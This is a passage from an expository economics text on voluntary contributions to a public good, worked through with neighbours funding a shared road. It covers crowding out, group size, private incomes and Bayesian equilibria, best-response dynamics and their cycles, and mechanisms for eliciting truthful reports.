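where $f_i'$ is the share of extra income that person $i$ would spend on the public good. The answer is always smaller than the smallest $f_i'$ among two or more contributors. A single contributor who would spend only a tenth of any extra income on the road is enough to keep the group's response below a tenth.

A hundred contributors with the payoff $x \times G$ would raise the total by about 0.01 for each extra unit of income and cut their gifts by about 0.99 for each unit an outside donor gave. Cornes and Hartley conclude that large groups are approximately neutral even to transfers that involve non-contributors, because the contributors' income has little effect on the total.

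The shortfall grows quickly with the size of the group. If everyone has an income of 8:

| People | Each gives | Equilibrium total | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 7.62 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 7.92 | 400 |

The equilibrium total can never pass 8, because that is everyone's dropout value. McGuire and Shrestha show more generally that as a group of identical people grows, each gift shrinks towards zero and the total approaches the dropout value without passing it. The efficient total, by contrast, rises by 4 with every person who joins.

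If people differ, growth also changes who gives, because the rising total passes the lower dropout values first. If four copies of the three-person group share one road, there are four people at each income of 10, 8 and 3. The total is 8, and the people with an income of 8 stop giving. Only the richest third contribute after that, however many more copies join.

With a continuous spread of incomes, the contributors become an ever thinner slice at the top. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved that the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows. Using the payoff $x \times G$ and incomes spread evenly between 0 and 10, the approximate figures are:

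| Population | Total | Share who contribute | Number who contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 27% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.56 | 4.4% | 44 |
| 100,000 | 9.96 | 0.45% | 450 |

The number of contributors still grows, as Cornes and Hartley also note, but 100,000 people together contribute only as much as one person with an income of 20 would alone.

Andreoni considered this a serious problem for the theory because large charities collect small gifts from many people. He wrote that the model "fails to confirm even the broadest empirical observations about charity". He thought a realistic model must include reasons for giving other than the size of the total.

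### When some people can contribute more cheaply

Neutrality also depends on everybody paying the same for a unit of the public good. If participant $i$ pays $p_i$ per unit and has the payoff $x \times G$, the equilibrium total with $n$ contributors is

$$G = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{w_i}{p_i}.$$

A contributor's income adds more to the total if their cost is low. When participant 2 owns a digger and pays 0.8 per unit, the total is 6.67. If participant 1 then gives one unit of income to participant 2, the total rises to 6.75. Participant 1's payoff rises from 44.4 to 45.6 and participant 2's from 35.6 to 36.5, so participant 1 gains by giving income away. Cornes and Hartley prove that a transfer from a higher-cost contributor to a lower-cost one benefits every contributor, as long as nobody stops giving. The total can rise even if some of the money is lost in the transfer. If participant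 2 receives only 0.9 of the unit, the total still rises from 6.67 to 6.71.

It doesn't follow that anyone should want to be the cheap provider. Cornes and Hartley calculate one person's payoff at different unit costs when everybody has an income of 1 and the payoff $x \times G$, and everyone else's unit cost stays at 1:

| Own cost per unit | Payoff with one other person | Payoff with three other people |
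|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A person whose cost is 2 gives nothing and relies on what the others provide. With one other person, cutting that cost to 1 lowers the person's payoff from 0.50 to 0.44, because the person starts to give and the other gives less. The person is better off than at a cost of 2 only if the cost falls below 0.5.

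With three others, the person's payoff keeps falling, from 0.75 to 0.50, as their cost drops from 1.33 to 0.5. Once the cost reaches 0.5, the other three give nothing, and further cuts raise the payoff. The person needs a cost below one third to do better than someone who never gives. A household that could get a digger before the neighbours fill their envelopes may therefore prefer not to, even if the digger is free.

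When materials become cheaper for everyone, the total always rises, and if the contributors are identical, they all gain. Otherwise, some may lose. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, the cost falls by a tenth for two people with different tastes. The one who switches readily between private consumption and the public good gives much more, and their payoff falls from 1.47 to 1.44, while the other gives less, and their payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

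## What if the others' incomes or values are private?

Participant 1 needed to know the neighbours' incomes, 8 and 3, to work out the equilibrium total of 6. On a real road, households know their own finances but can only guess at their neighbours'. They can still calculate how much to contribute, but they have to account for every income the neighbours might have.

Suppose two households each have a payoff equal to private consumption times total contributions, as before. Each has an income of 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the two incomes are independent. Both households know these odds, but each sees only its own income.

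### A rule for every income

Because incomes are private, a strategy is a rule, $g_i(w_i)$, that sets a contribution for each income participant $i$ might have. The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every participant and every possible income $w_i$, the amount $g_i(w_i)$ is the $g$ that maximises

$$E\Big[u_i\Big(w_i - g,\; g + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j(w_j)\Big)\Big],$$

where $E$ is the average over the others' possible incomes, weighted by their probabilities. A household's rule has to be right even for the income it doesn't have, because its neighbour can't see which income it has and responds to the whole rule.

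If the best contribution is neither nothing nor everything, a slightly larger one must bring no gain on average:

$$E\left[\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial G} - \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}\right] = 0.$$

This is the earlier first-order condition, averaged over the others' possible contributions. The average makes it much harder to use because the slopes of the payoff depend on the total, which now has many possible values. A household with nineteen neighbours, each with two possible incomes and their own contribution rule, faces $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations of incomes. As Barbieri and Malueg put it, a participant has to forecast the distribution of every other person's contribution and then work out the distribution of the sum.

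### When only the expected total matters

With the payoff $x \times G$, the problem almost disappears. The slopes are $\partial u_i/\partial G = x_i$ and $\partial u_i/\partial x_i = G$, so the condition is $x_i = E[G]$. Participant $i$ keeps an amount equal to the *expected* total, which gives

$$g_i(w_i) = \max\left\{\frac{w_i - E[G_{-i}]}{2},\; 0\right\}.$$

The best response is the same as before, except that it uses the others' expected total instead of their actual total. It doesn't matter whether the neighbours will give 4 for certain or either 0 or 8 with equal chance.

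Let $m$ be the average contribution of each of the two households. A household with an income of 1 gives $(1-m)/2$, and one with an income of 2 gives $(2-m)/2$. The average of these must itself be $m$, so $m = (1.5 - m)/2$ and $m = 0.5$. The rule is to give 0.25 with an income of 1 and 0.75 with an income of 2. If the households could see each other's incomes, they would give different amounts:

| Incomes | Gifts if incomes are private | Total | Gifts if incomes are known | Total |
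|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 |

The total contribution averages 1 whether incomes are public or private, but it varies more when they are private. Two poor households each give less than they would if they knew each other's incomes, because the other might be rich, and two rich households give more. Privacy raises the expected payoff of a household with an income of 2 from 1.39 to 1.56, since it no longer pays for everything when its neighbour is poor. The expected payoff of a household with an income of 1 falls from 0.72 to 0.56.

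Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, both households always wish they had contributed a different amount once they see what the other gave, because each expected 0.5 and the other gave either 0.25 or 0.75. For example, a household with an income of 2 that sees a contribution of 0.25 wishes it had given 0.875 instead of 0.75. Its loss is only 1/64, a quarter of the squared difference between the contribution it expected and the one it saw.

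### Which payoffs allow the shortcut

Barbieri and Malueg looked for every payoff with this convenient property. They require the difference between the two slopes to be linear in the total, so that averaging it requires only the average total. The payoffs that qualify are

$$u(x, G) = H(x) + K(x)\,G + v(x + G),$$

where $H$, $K$ and $v$ are functions of one variable. The term $v(x+G)$ has no effect on the choice, because $x + G$ is full income, which the participant can't change by giving more or less. Taking the slopes of the other two terms leaves

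$$K(x_i) - H'(x_i) = K'(x_i)\,E[G].$$

Dividing by $K'$ gives $Q(x_i) = E[G]$, with $Q = (K - H')/K'$. $Q$ is the inverse of the function $\psi$ in the replacement function, so it gives the total at which a contributor would keep $x$. For the payoff $x \times G$, $H = v = 0$ and $K(x) = x$, so $Q(x) = x$.

The family includes quadratic payoffs and $x^{\alpha} G$ for any positive $\alpha$, but excludes $x^{\alpha}G^{\beta}$ when $\beta$ is not 1. A quadratic approximates any smooth payoff over a short enough range, so the expected total is a reasonable guide whenever the neighbours' possible contributions are close together.

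The idea comes from the refundable pledges mentioned at the start, where neighbours get their money back if the pledges don't cover the cost. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2009) assumed that the unknown cost was equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. The chance that the pledges cover the cost is then proportional to their total, so each person needs to forecast only how much the others will pledge in total, on average.

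### Existence and uniqueness

Barbieri and Malueg prove that a game with these payoffs has exactly one equilibrium. They assume that both goods are normal, that nobody would give away their whole income, and that at least one person would sometimes give if nobody else did. The proof adapts Cornes and Hartley's graph by plotting averages.

Let $G$ now be the expected total and $G_i$ participant $i$'s expected contribution. The others then give $G - G_i$ on average. If $b_i(w_i, G - G_i)$ is $i$'s best response with income $w_i$, averaging over $i$'s possible incomes gives

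$$G_i = E\big[b_i(w_i,\; G - G_i)\big].$$

For each $G$, this equation has one solution for $G_i$. The solution falls as $G$ rises, because a contributor cuts back when others give more, but by less than they added. The sum of the $G_i$ therefore also falls as $G$ rises, so it meets the 45-degree line at most once. It does meet the line, because the sum is at least $G$ when $G$ is what one person would give alone, on average, and is zero once $G$ is so large that nobody gives even at their highest possible income. The expected total where they meet determines each $G_i$, and so each person's rule.

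In the two-household example, as long as the poorer type still gives, the equation becomes $G_i = 1.5 - G$. This is the earlier replacement function with the average income, 1.5, in place of a known income. Adding the two households' equations gives $3 - 2G = G$, so the expected total is 1.

Normality does as much work in this proof as it did with known incomes. Suppose two people differ in how much they value the road, and person $i$'s payoff is

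$$\theta_i\left(4G - \frac{G^2}{2}\right) - g_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1/2 or 1 with equal chance and only $i$ knows which. Each person should give $4 - 1/\theta_i$ minus the other's expected gift. The shortcut still works, but the public good isn't normal. The two average gifts must sum to 2.5, and nothing determines how they divide it. Both people giving 0.75 or 1.75, depending on their $\theta$, is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if one gives 0.5 or 1.5 and the other gives 1 or 2.

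Uniqueness is harder to establish outside the linear family. Barbieri and Malueg cite Bag and Roy, who say they can't guarantee a unique expected total even with two players and two types. In *Bayesian equilibrium in a public good economy*, Hon-Snir, Shitovitz and Spiegel (2010) study a version in which people choose their private consumption before they know their income and contribute whatever is left. They show that an equilibrium exists under normality conditions. They prove that it is unique when people can be ranked from the best to the worst informed, and when there are only two types of consumer.

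### When the average is not enough

Suppose the payoff is $3 \ln G - g$, and the neighbours will give either 1 or 3 between them, with equal chance. If they were certain to give the average, 2, the first-order condition would be $3/(g + 2) = 1$ and the best response would be 1. With the uncertainty, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{g+1} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{g+3} = 1,$$

which simplifies to $g^2 + g - 3 = 0$. The solution is about 1.30, so the uncertainty alone increases the gift by 30 percent.

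To see why, suppose a participant gives 1 anyway. The total will be 2 or 4, and one more unit is worth 3/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. The average is 1.125, which is more than the unit costs, so the participant should give more. The marginal benefit, $3/G$, is convex. It falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a shortfall in the neighbours' gifts raises the value of another unit by more than an equal surplus lowers it. People who save more when their future income is less certain do so for a similar reason.

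If the marginal benefit is linear in the total, only the neighbours' average contribution matters. If it is concave, uncertainty lowers giving. For example, a marginal benefit of $(25 - G^2)/16$ also equals 1 when the total is 3, so the best response is again 1 if the neighbours are certain to give 2. If they are equally likely to give 1 or 3, the best response drops to 0.83.

A participant's attitude to risk thus affects the contribution when incomes are private, even though it made no difference when they were known. If the two households could see each other's incomes, they would give the same with the payoff $\ln x + \ln G$ as with $x \times G$. When incomes are private, the logarithmic payoff raises the gifts from 0.25 and 0.75 to about 0.28 and 0.76, and the expected total from 1 to 1.04. This 4 percent rise is much smaller than the 30 percent above, partly because each household also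 expects the other to give more.

A single person's response to uncertainty may not carry over to a group in which everyone adjusts to everyone else. According to *The effect of uncertainty on interactive behaviour*, it largely carries over if the players are alike, the normality conditions hold and they all face the same uncertainty. *Uncertainty and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* also covers people who are unsure how much they themselves value the good. In its numerical examples, more uncertainty of this kind can raise or lower the person's own welfare.

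### Riskier incomes

With payoffs in the linear family, uncertainty about the neighbours doesn't affect a participant directly. It can still change their average gift, and a participant responds to that. Return to the three people with incomes 10, 8 and 3, and suppose the others no longer know participant 2's income. They know only that it averages 8:

| Participant 2's income | Participant 1 gives | Participant 2 gives | Expected total |
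|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 or 12, equal chance | 4 | 0 or 4 | 6 |
| 2 or 14, equal chance | 3.71 | 0 or 5.14 | 6.29 |

In the second row, participant 2 gives 2 less with the low income and 2 more with the high one, so the average is unchanged and participant 1 has no reason to change. In the last row, participant 2 can't give less than zero with an income of 2, so the smaller gift no longer offsets the larger one. The average gift rises to 2.57, participant 1 gives slightly less, and the expected total rises.

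A curved rule has the same effect without anyone reaching zero. If the rule is convex, meaning each extra unit of income adds more to the gift than the one before, spreading out the possible incomes raises the average gift, while a concave rule lowers it. Barbieri and Malueg prove that the other participants offset only part of the change, so the expected total moves in the same direction.

They calculated how much this matters for two people with the payoff $x^b + x^a G$, whose incomes are 1, 1.5 or 2 and average 1.5. The entries are each person's average gift:

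| Each person's income | Concave rule ($a = 3/4$, $b = 1/4$) | Straight rule ($a = b = 1/2$) | Convex rule ($a = 1/4$, $b = 3/4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1.5 or 2, equal chance | 0.4990 | 0.5 | 0.5011 |
| 1 or 2, equal chance | 0.4985 | 0.5 | 0.5017 |

These effects are tiny. Replacing a known income with a coin toss between 1 and 2 changes the average gift by only about a third of one percent, even though the risk is large. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the curvature of the rule, and Barbieri and Malueg found no simple feature of the payoff that predicts which will happen.

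They also simulated payoffs of the form $x^{\alpha}G^{\beta}$, which lie outside the linear family. As they raised the chance of an extreme income from 10 to 90 percent, the average gift rose from 0.376 to 0.384 with $\alpha = 3/4$ and $\beta = 1/2$, but fell from 0.665 to 0.647 with $\alpha = 5/4$ and $\beta = 2$. They call the first rule concave and the second convex, but the gifts they list curve very slightly the other way in each case. Curvature explains little of the change, because even people with the middle income changed their gifts by nearly as much as the average. Most of the effect comes from uncertainty about the other person's gift, which matters directly when the first-order condition isn't linear. The overall change of 2 or 3 percent is modest, but several times larger than the effects in the table.

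### Taxes on incomes nobody else can see

The effect of a tax on private gifts depends on whether the tax changes the risk in people's incomes. Suppose the government puts 0.2 into the pool and charges each of the two people a fixed 0.1, which leaves that risk unchanged. Both people contribute at every possible income, so private gifts fall by 0.2 and crowding out is one for one, as with known incomes. If a person cannot cut their gift by the full tax at some possible income, private gifts fall by less than 0.2.

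Now suppose the government collects the same expected amount with a proportional tax of 6.67 percent. Someone with an income of 1 pays 0.067, and someone with an income of 2 pays 0.133. The tax brings incomes closer together, and the table above shows that less risk means smaller average gifts under the convex rule. For the three equally likely incomes in that table, private gifts fall by 0.2003 when the government contributes 0.2, so the pool ends up slightly smaller than if the government had done nothing.

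With the concave rule, private gifts fall by only 0.1997. Crowding out can exceed one for one, but in this example the excess is 0.15 percent of the government's payment. An excess this small would be very hard to detect in data on real donations, and a government could ignore it.

A tax returned to everyone in equal payments also narrows the spread of incomes, so it changes the average gift in the same way. When incomes are known, moving money between contributors doesn't change the total. *Neutrality and the private provision of public goods with incomplete information* (Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky, 1994) gives three conditions for this neutrality to hold when incomes are private. We can use the two households with incomes of 1 or 2 to see how each condition fails.

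The first condition is that people contribute at every income they might have. If household 1 always hands 0.2 to household 2, it contributes 0.2 less, household 2 contributes 0.2 more, and the expected total stays at 1. If it always hands over 0.5, its lower possible income becomes 0.5, at which it would contribute nothing, and the expected total rises to 1.07. This happens even if household 1 is rich, because household 2 can't see that and responds to the average.

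Redistribution must also reveal nothing about anyone's income. Suppose the council moves 0.1 from the richer household to the poorer one whenever their incomes differ. If no money moves, each household learns that the other has the same income. Two rich households would then contribute 1.33 in total, down from 1.5 when neither knew the other's income, and two poor ones would contribute 0.67, up from 0.5.

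The last condition is that redistribution must not make people's private information less useful to them. Suppose the two households agree to share their incomes equally, but must fill their envelopes before they do. Each household knows its own income, but that now gives it only a rough idea of what it will have to spend. Its best rule is to give 0.375 if poor and 0.625 if rich, instead of 0.25 and 0.75. The total still averages 1, but it is 0.75 when both are poor and 1.25 when both are rich.

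### Private values

People's altruism can also be private. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) analyzes a group that gets a public good only if enough members contribute, when nobody knows exactly how altruistic the others are. The solution is again a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, with each person's degree of altruism as their type.

When people differ in the value $\theta_i$ that they place on the good, economists would expect those who value it more to give more. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* proposes a way to check this from contributions alone. Suppose the payoff is $\theta_i \Omega(G) - g_i$, where $\Omega$ is a known benefit function. The first-order condition is $\theta_i E[\Omega'(G)] = 1$, so a researcher who sees many groups' contributions can work out the value behind a gift of $g$:

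$$\theta(g) = \frac{1}{E\big[\Omega'(g + G_{-i})\big]}.$$

In a symmetric equilibrium with independent values, $\theta(g)$ has to rise with $g$, so if it falls anywhere, the contributions can't have come from such an equilibrium.

A researcher learns nothing new from the test if the benefit is concave, as is usually assumed. A larger gift then goes with a lower expected $\Omega'$, and so with a higher $\theta$, whatever contributions the researcher observes. The test can fail only when the benefit is S-shaped, as when the first repairs to a road do little good.

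In one example, two players can each give up to 1, and the marginal benefit is $11/4 + G - G^2$, where $G$ is the total contribution. The marginal benefit rises until the total reaches one half and then falls. If the average gift is 7/12, the inferred value rises with the gift over the whole range. If the average gift is 5/12, the inferred value falls as the gift increases from 0 to 1/12, because the total is then usually in the range where the marginal benefit is still rising. Contributions that imply a falling value would be grounds for rejecting the model.

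The only real data the test has been applied to so far are bids for asphalt-paving contracts. It gave some evidence against rising strategies in Sweden, which had a cartel, but none in Finland, which also had one. It gave no strong evidence against them in California, where nobody had found a cartel. Nobody knows yet how informative the test would be about contributions to a public good.

### Neighbours who disagree about the odds

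All the examples so far assume what economists call a common prior, where each person's beliefs come from one shared probability distribution, updated with what that person privately knows. Real neighbours may disagree about that distribution.

Suppose participants 1 and 2 have their usual incomes of 10 and 8, which everyone knows. Participant 1 is sure that participant 3 has inherited money and has an income of 15. Participant 2 is sure that participant 3 still has an income of 3. All three know about the disagreement, but only participant 3 knows who is right. With the payoff $x \times G$, participant 1 gives 0.4 and participant 2 gives 3.8. Participant 3 gives 5.4 with the inheritance and nothing without it.

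Participant 2 gives almost twice as much as in the original equilibrium, because they don't believe in the inheritance but know that participant 1 does and is relying on it. If there is no inheritance, the total is 4.2 instead of 6. If there is one, the total is 9.6 instead of the 8.33 it would have been if everyone had known.

The definition of equilibrium needs only a small change to cover such cases. For each type they might be, each person best-responds to the others' rules under their *own* beliefs. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, prove that such an equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous in the contributions and the beliefs meet a condition called absolute continuity. This requires one reference distribution, with independent types, that gives some probability to every event that any player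 considers possible. Any game with finitely many types satisfies it, including the one with the disputed inheritance.

The proof turns the game into one with a common prior. A player who thinks an event is twice as likely as the reference distribution implies will make the same choices as a player who accepts that distribution but gets double the payoff when the event occurs. After reweighting everyone's payoffs this way, one can apply the standard existence theorems.

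Kojevnikov and Song also work through a public good that needs only one contributor. For example, either of two neighbours can clear a shared drain, which is worth 1 to each of them. Each knows only their own cost and expects the other's to be close to it, but they disagree about how close. In equilibrium, each clears the drain if their cost is below a cut-off. At the cut-off, the cost equals the chance that the other neighbour will not clear the drain. In the simpler case where both think the other's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the cut-off is 2/3.

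The condition fails when several people see the same signal and the signal can take any value in a continuous range. Such games may still have an equilibrium, but Kojevnikov and Song discuss one that doesn't, though it isn't a contribution game. Their results also don't show that there is only one equilibrium.

People may also disagree about what the money will achieve. *Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Gravel, 2019) models contributors with different beliefs about the benefit a given total will bring, and finds a single Nash equilibrium in that model. A household that doubts the contractor is then in much the same position as one that doesn't care much about the road.

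## Can participants find the equilibrium from feedback alone?

A household that doesn't know its neighbours' incomes can watch what they do instead of working with probabilities. Suppose the neighbours fill their envelopes every year and the treasurer publishes the total. Each household subtracts its own gift, expects the others to give the same again, and makes its best response to that figure. (With the payoff $x \times G$ a household doesn't even need the treasurer, because dividing its payoff by what it kept gives the total.)

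### Everyone replies to last year's total

Suppose two people each have an income of 12 and a payoff of $x \times G$, where $x$ is the income a person keeps and $G$ is the total contributed. In equilibrium each gives 4. If both start by giving nothing, and each then chooses the best response to the other's previous contribution, they both give 6, then 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, getting closer to 4 each round.

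With a third person like them, the equilibrium gift is 3 each, but the group doesn't reach it. If all three start by giving nothing, each gives 6 the next year. Each then sees that the others gave 12 in total and gives nothing, and the following year all three give 6 again. If they start at 2 each, they alternate between 4 and 2 forever.

Four people do even worse. Their equilibrium gift is 2.4 each, but if they all start at 2.5, they each give 2.25, 2.63, 2.06, 2.91 and 1.64 over the next five years. The swings grow until all four alternate between giving 6 and giving nothing.

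The reason is a short calculation. While everyone gives something, participant $i$ gives $(w_i - G + g_i)/2$ next year, where $G$ and $g_i$ are this year's figures. Adding this up over $n$ people whose incomes sum to $W$ gives

$$G(t+1) = \frac{W}{2} - \frac{n-1}{2}\,G(t).$$

The equilibrium total $G^*$ solves the same equation with $G^*$ on both sides, so subtracting one from the other leaves

$$G(t+1) - G^* = -\frac{n-1}{2}\,\big(G(t) - G^*\big).$$

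Each year the error in the total changes sign and its size is multiplied by $(n-1)/2$, which is 1/2 for two people, 1 for three, 3/2 for four and 9.5 for twenty. The error in the difference between two people's gifts halves every year, whatever the size of the group. People therefore soon sort out who gives more than whom, but groups of three or more keep missing the equilibrium total.

Economists first met this problem in the Cournot oligopoly, where firms respond to each other's output. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz (2008), in *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered*, recount that Palander published the argument in Swedish in 1939 and that Theocharis rediscovered it twenty years later. In Palander's version, which is more general, the equilibrium is stable if $n-1$ times the slope of the best response lies between −1 and 1. With the payoff $x \times G^2$, where the slope is −1/3, three contributors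 converge and four is the borderline case. With $x^2 \times G$, where the slope is −2/3, three contributors diverge.

Neither Palander nor Theocharis took account of the floor at zero, which can help or hurt convergence. It helps in the running example, where the three participants have incomes of 10, 8 and 3. After going from (5, 4, 1.5) to (2.25, 0.75, 0), their contributions move to (4.63, 2.88, 0), then to (3.56, 1.69, 0), and approach (4, 2, 0). They settle because participant 3 has dropped out, leaving only two contributors.

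But having only two contributors in equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a group will reach it. One of the oligopolies that Cánovas and colleagues describe translates into five households with incomes of 7, 5, 3, 3 and 3. In equilibrium the first two give 3 and 1, and the total is 4. Suppose that one year only the richest household gives, and it gives 1. The next year the others give 2, 1, 1 and 1 in response, while the richest gives 3.5 because no one else gave. The year after, the poorer four give nothing because the others gave so much, and the richest goes back to 1. The gifts alternate in this way from any starting gift by the richest household between 0 and 2, so this group has infinitely many cycles.

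In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied firms whose best response is the one in the running example, with the gap between the highest possible price and the firm's unit cost in place of income. They proved that when all firms respond simultaneously, they always end in an equilibrium or a two-period cycle. Neighbours who have alternated between good and bad years for a decade can therefore expect the alternation to continue.

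### Moving only part of the way

A cautious household might move only a fraction $a$ of the way from last year's gift towards its best response. The error in the total then changes by the factor

$$1 - a - a\,\frac{n-1}{2} = 1 - \frac{a(n+1)}{2},$$

which lies between −1 and 1 when

$$a < \frac{4}{n+1}.$$

Contributions converge if $a$ is below 1 for three people, 0.8 for four and 0.19 for twenty. The three people with incomes of 12 who cycled between 0 and 6 reach 3 in a single step if they move halfway to their best responses. In general, $a = 2/(n+1)$ removes the error in the total in one step, as long as nobody's contribution hits zero, but differences between people shrink slowly. With twenty households and this $a$, the error in a difference takes about fourteen years to halve.

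In *A linear oligopoly model with adaptive expectations*, Szidarovszky and Okuguchi (1988) studied firms that revise their beliefs gradually. Each firm moves its expectation of the others' output a fraction $a$ of the way towards what it last saw, then makes a full best response to that expectation. Because the best response is linear in the expectation, this is equivalent to moving output a fraction $a$ of the way towards the best response. They found that output converges to the equilibrium only if $a$ is below $4/(n+1)$.

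To choose a safe $a$, a household needs a rough idea of how many others contribute. Without one, it can take smaller steps each year, so that they eventually fall below whatever limit is safe. If the steps shrink too fast, though, the household will stop moving before it reaches the equilibrium.

### Taking turns

The neighbours can also avoid the cycles by changing their gifts one at a time. To see why this works, consider the function

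$$P(g) = \sum_i \big(w_i g_i - g_i^2\big) - \sum_{i<j} g_i g_j.$$

The terms of $P$ that contain $g_i$ are $w_i g_i - g_i^2 - g_i G_{-i}$. Participant $i$'s payoff, $(w_i - g_i)(G_{-i} + g_i)$, contains the same terms plus $w_i G_{-i}$, which $i$ can't affect. So $P$ is a potential function, like the one in Bramoullé and colleagues' uniqueness proof. Monderer and Shapley, who introduced the idea in 1996, call a game with such a function a potential game.

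Every best response by one person at a time pushes $P$ up, unless that person is already giving the right amount. Its only peak is the equilibrium. In the running example, starting from nothing:

| Who moves | Gifts afterwards | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| nobody yet | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Participant 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 25 |
| Participant 2 | 5, 1.5, 0 | 27.25 |
| Participant 3 | 5, 1.5, 0 | 27.25 |
| Participant 1 | 4.25, 1.5, 0 | 27.81 |
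| Participant 2 | 4.25, 1.88, 0 | 27.95 |
| in the limit | 4, 2, 0 | 28 |

The function also explains the cycle of the three people with incomes of 12. $P$ is 0 both when all give nothing and when all give 6, and it peaks at 54 when each gives 3. Because they all change their gifts at once, they jump past the peak to a point where $P$ has the same value as before. The peak isn't the best outcome for the group, however, because $P$ leaves out what each gift brings to the others.

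Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, asked how long turn-taking needs when chance decides whose turn it is. In their model each person cuts their gift by $\delta$ for every unit a neighbour adds. Near a stable equilibrium, each turn multiplies the distance to it by about

$$1 - \frac{1 + \delta\lambda_{\min}}{n},$$

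where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network that links the contributors. When everyone shares one pool, $\lambda_{\min}$ is −1, and with the payoff $x \times G$, $\delta$ is one half. Over a round of $n$ turns the distance then falls by about two fifths, whether there are three households or three hundred.

On other networks the process can be very slow. If $\delta\lambda_{\min}$ is close to −1, the formula gives almost no progress per turn. Misiak and Dziubiński also simulated a delay that the formula doesn't capture. People who give nothing can stay out until the rest have nearly settled, then start giving and unsettle everyone again. Two of their networks, a star of five people and a ring of four plus one isolated person, have identical eigenvalues, but the process is much slower on the ring when $\delta$ is near one half.

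Participants who adjust in turn may never reach the equilibrium when benefits run in one direction. Suppose participant 1 benefits from participant 2's work, 2 from 3's and 3 from 1's, and each wants their own contribution plus the one they benefit from to total 4. In equilibrium, each contributes 2. But if they start from zero and take turns choosing their best responses, their contributions after successive rounds are (4, 4, 0), (0, 4, 4), (0, 0, 4), (4, 0, 0) and then (4, 4, 0) again.

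*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) proves convergence for some of these one-sided networks, including every network without a loop. For example, on a steep road where each household's drain protects only the houses below it, the top household settles first, then the next one down.

### A noticeboard with a trial total

The neighbours need not wait years for feedback if an organiser can question them before anyone pays. The organiser posts a trial total $G$ on a noticeboard, and each person replies with $r_i(G)$, the amount they would give if that were the final total.

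In the running example, participants' replies to trial totals of 5, 6 and 7 sum to 8, 6 and 4, so the organiser can stop at 6, where the replies add up to the trial total.

Because replies fall as the trial total rises, the equilibrium always lies between the trial total and the sum of the replies. The trial of 5 showed that it is between 5 and 8. At the midpoint, 6.5, the replies sum to 5, which narrows the range to between 5 and 6.5. Each further midpoint trial at least halves the range, and the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of households. Using the last sum as the next trial would be a mistake, because the trials would go from 5 to 8, then 2, then 15.

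This works only if participants reply truthfully, and they have a reason not to. Suppose the organiser collects what each person promised at the final trial, and participant 1 replies as if their income were 5.5 instead of 10. The total then settles at 4.5, with participant 1 giving 1 and participant 2 giving 3.5. Participant 1's payoff rises from 36 to 40.5, and participant 2's falls from 36 to 20.3. If both understate their incomes, and each chooses the best understatement given the other's, they reply as if their incomes were 6.4 and 4.4. The total is then 3.6, and both end up with 25.9.

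Making the promises non-binding doesn't help. Participant 1 can falsely promise 4.5 in the final trial and, if participant 2 trusts this and contributes 3.5, contribute 3.25 for a payoff of 45.6.

*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) describes a "weak mediator", an organiser who can only collect reports and give advice that nobody has to follow. The mediator computes an equilibrium with some deliberate randomness, so that one person's report hardly changes the advice to everybody else. A lie therefore gains the liar very little, even if the liar knows everything about the other players. The method also works for neighbours who disagree about the odds. With $n$ players, the most anyone can gain by lying or ignoring the advice shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n^{1/3}$.

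Unfortunately, this guarantee is too weak to be much use on the shared road. Cummings and colleagues measure gains relative to the full range of payoffs a game could produce. Take 1,000 households with incomes of 8. If the others all gave everything, a household could have a payoff of about 64,000, but in equilibrium it gets about 64, a thousandth of the range. Leaving constants aside, the permitted gain from lying is about a tenth of the range, or a hundred times the household's equilibrium payoff.

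Other schemes use payments to encourage honesty. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) adds payments to algorithms that self-interested participants use to compute a jointly optimal plan, so that the gain from lying vanishes in the long run. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) does something similar for participants who train a machine-learning model together. If the others are truthful, nobody can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by sending false messages. Both schemes need a way to make participants pay, and both are designed to reach a common optimum rather than the Nash equilibrium that the noticeboard is meant to find.

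### Without a noticeboard

Neighbours can also find the total by talking to the people next door. Each participant keeps a private estimate of the total, $T_i$, which starts at $n$ times their own gift. In every round they do three things:

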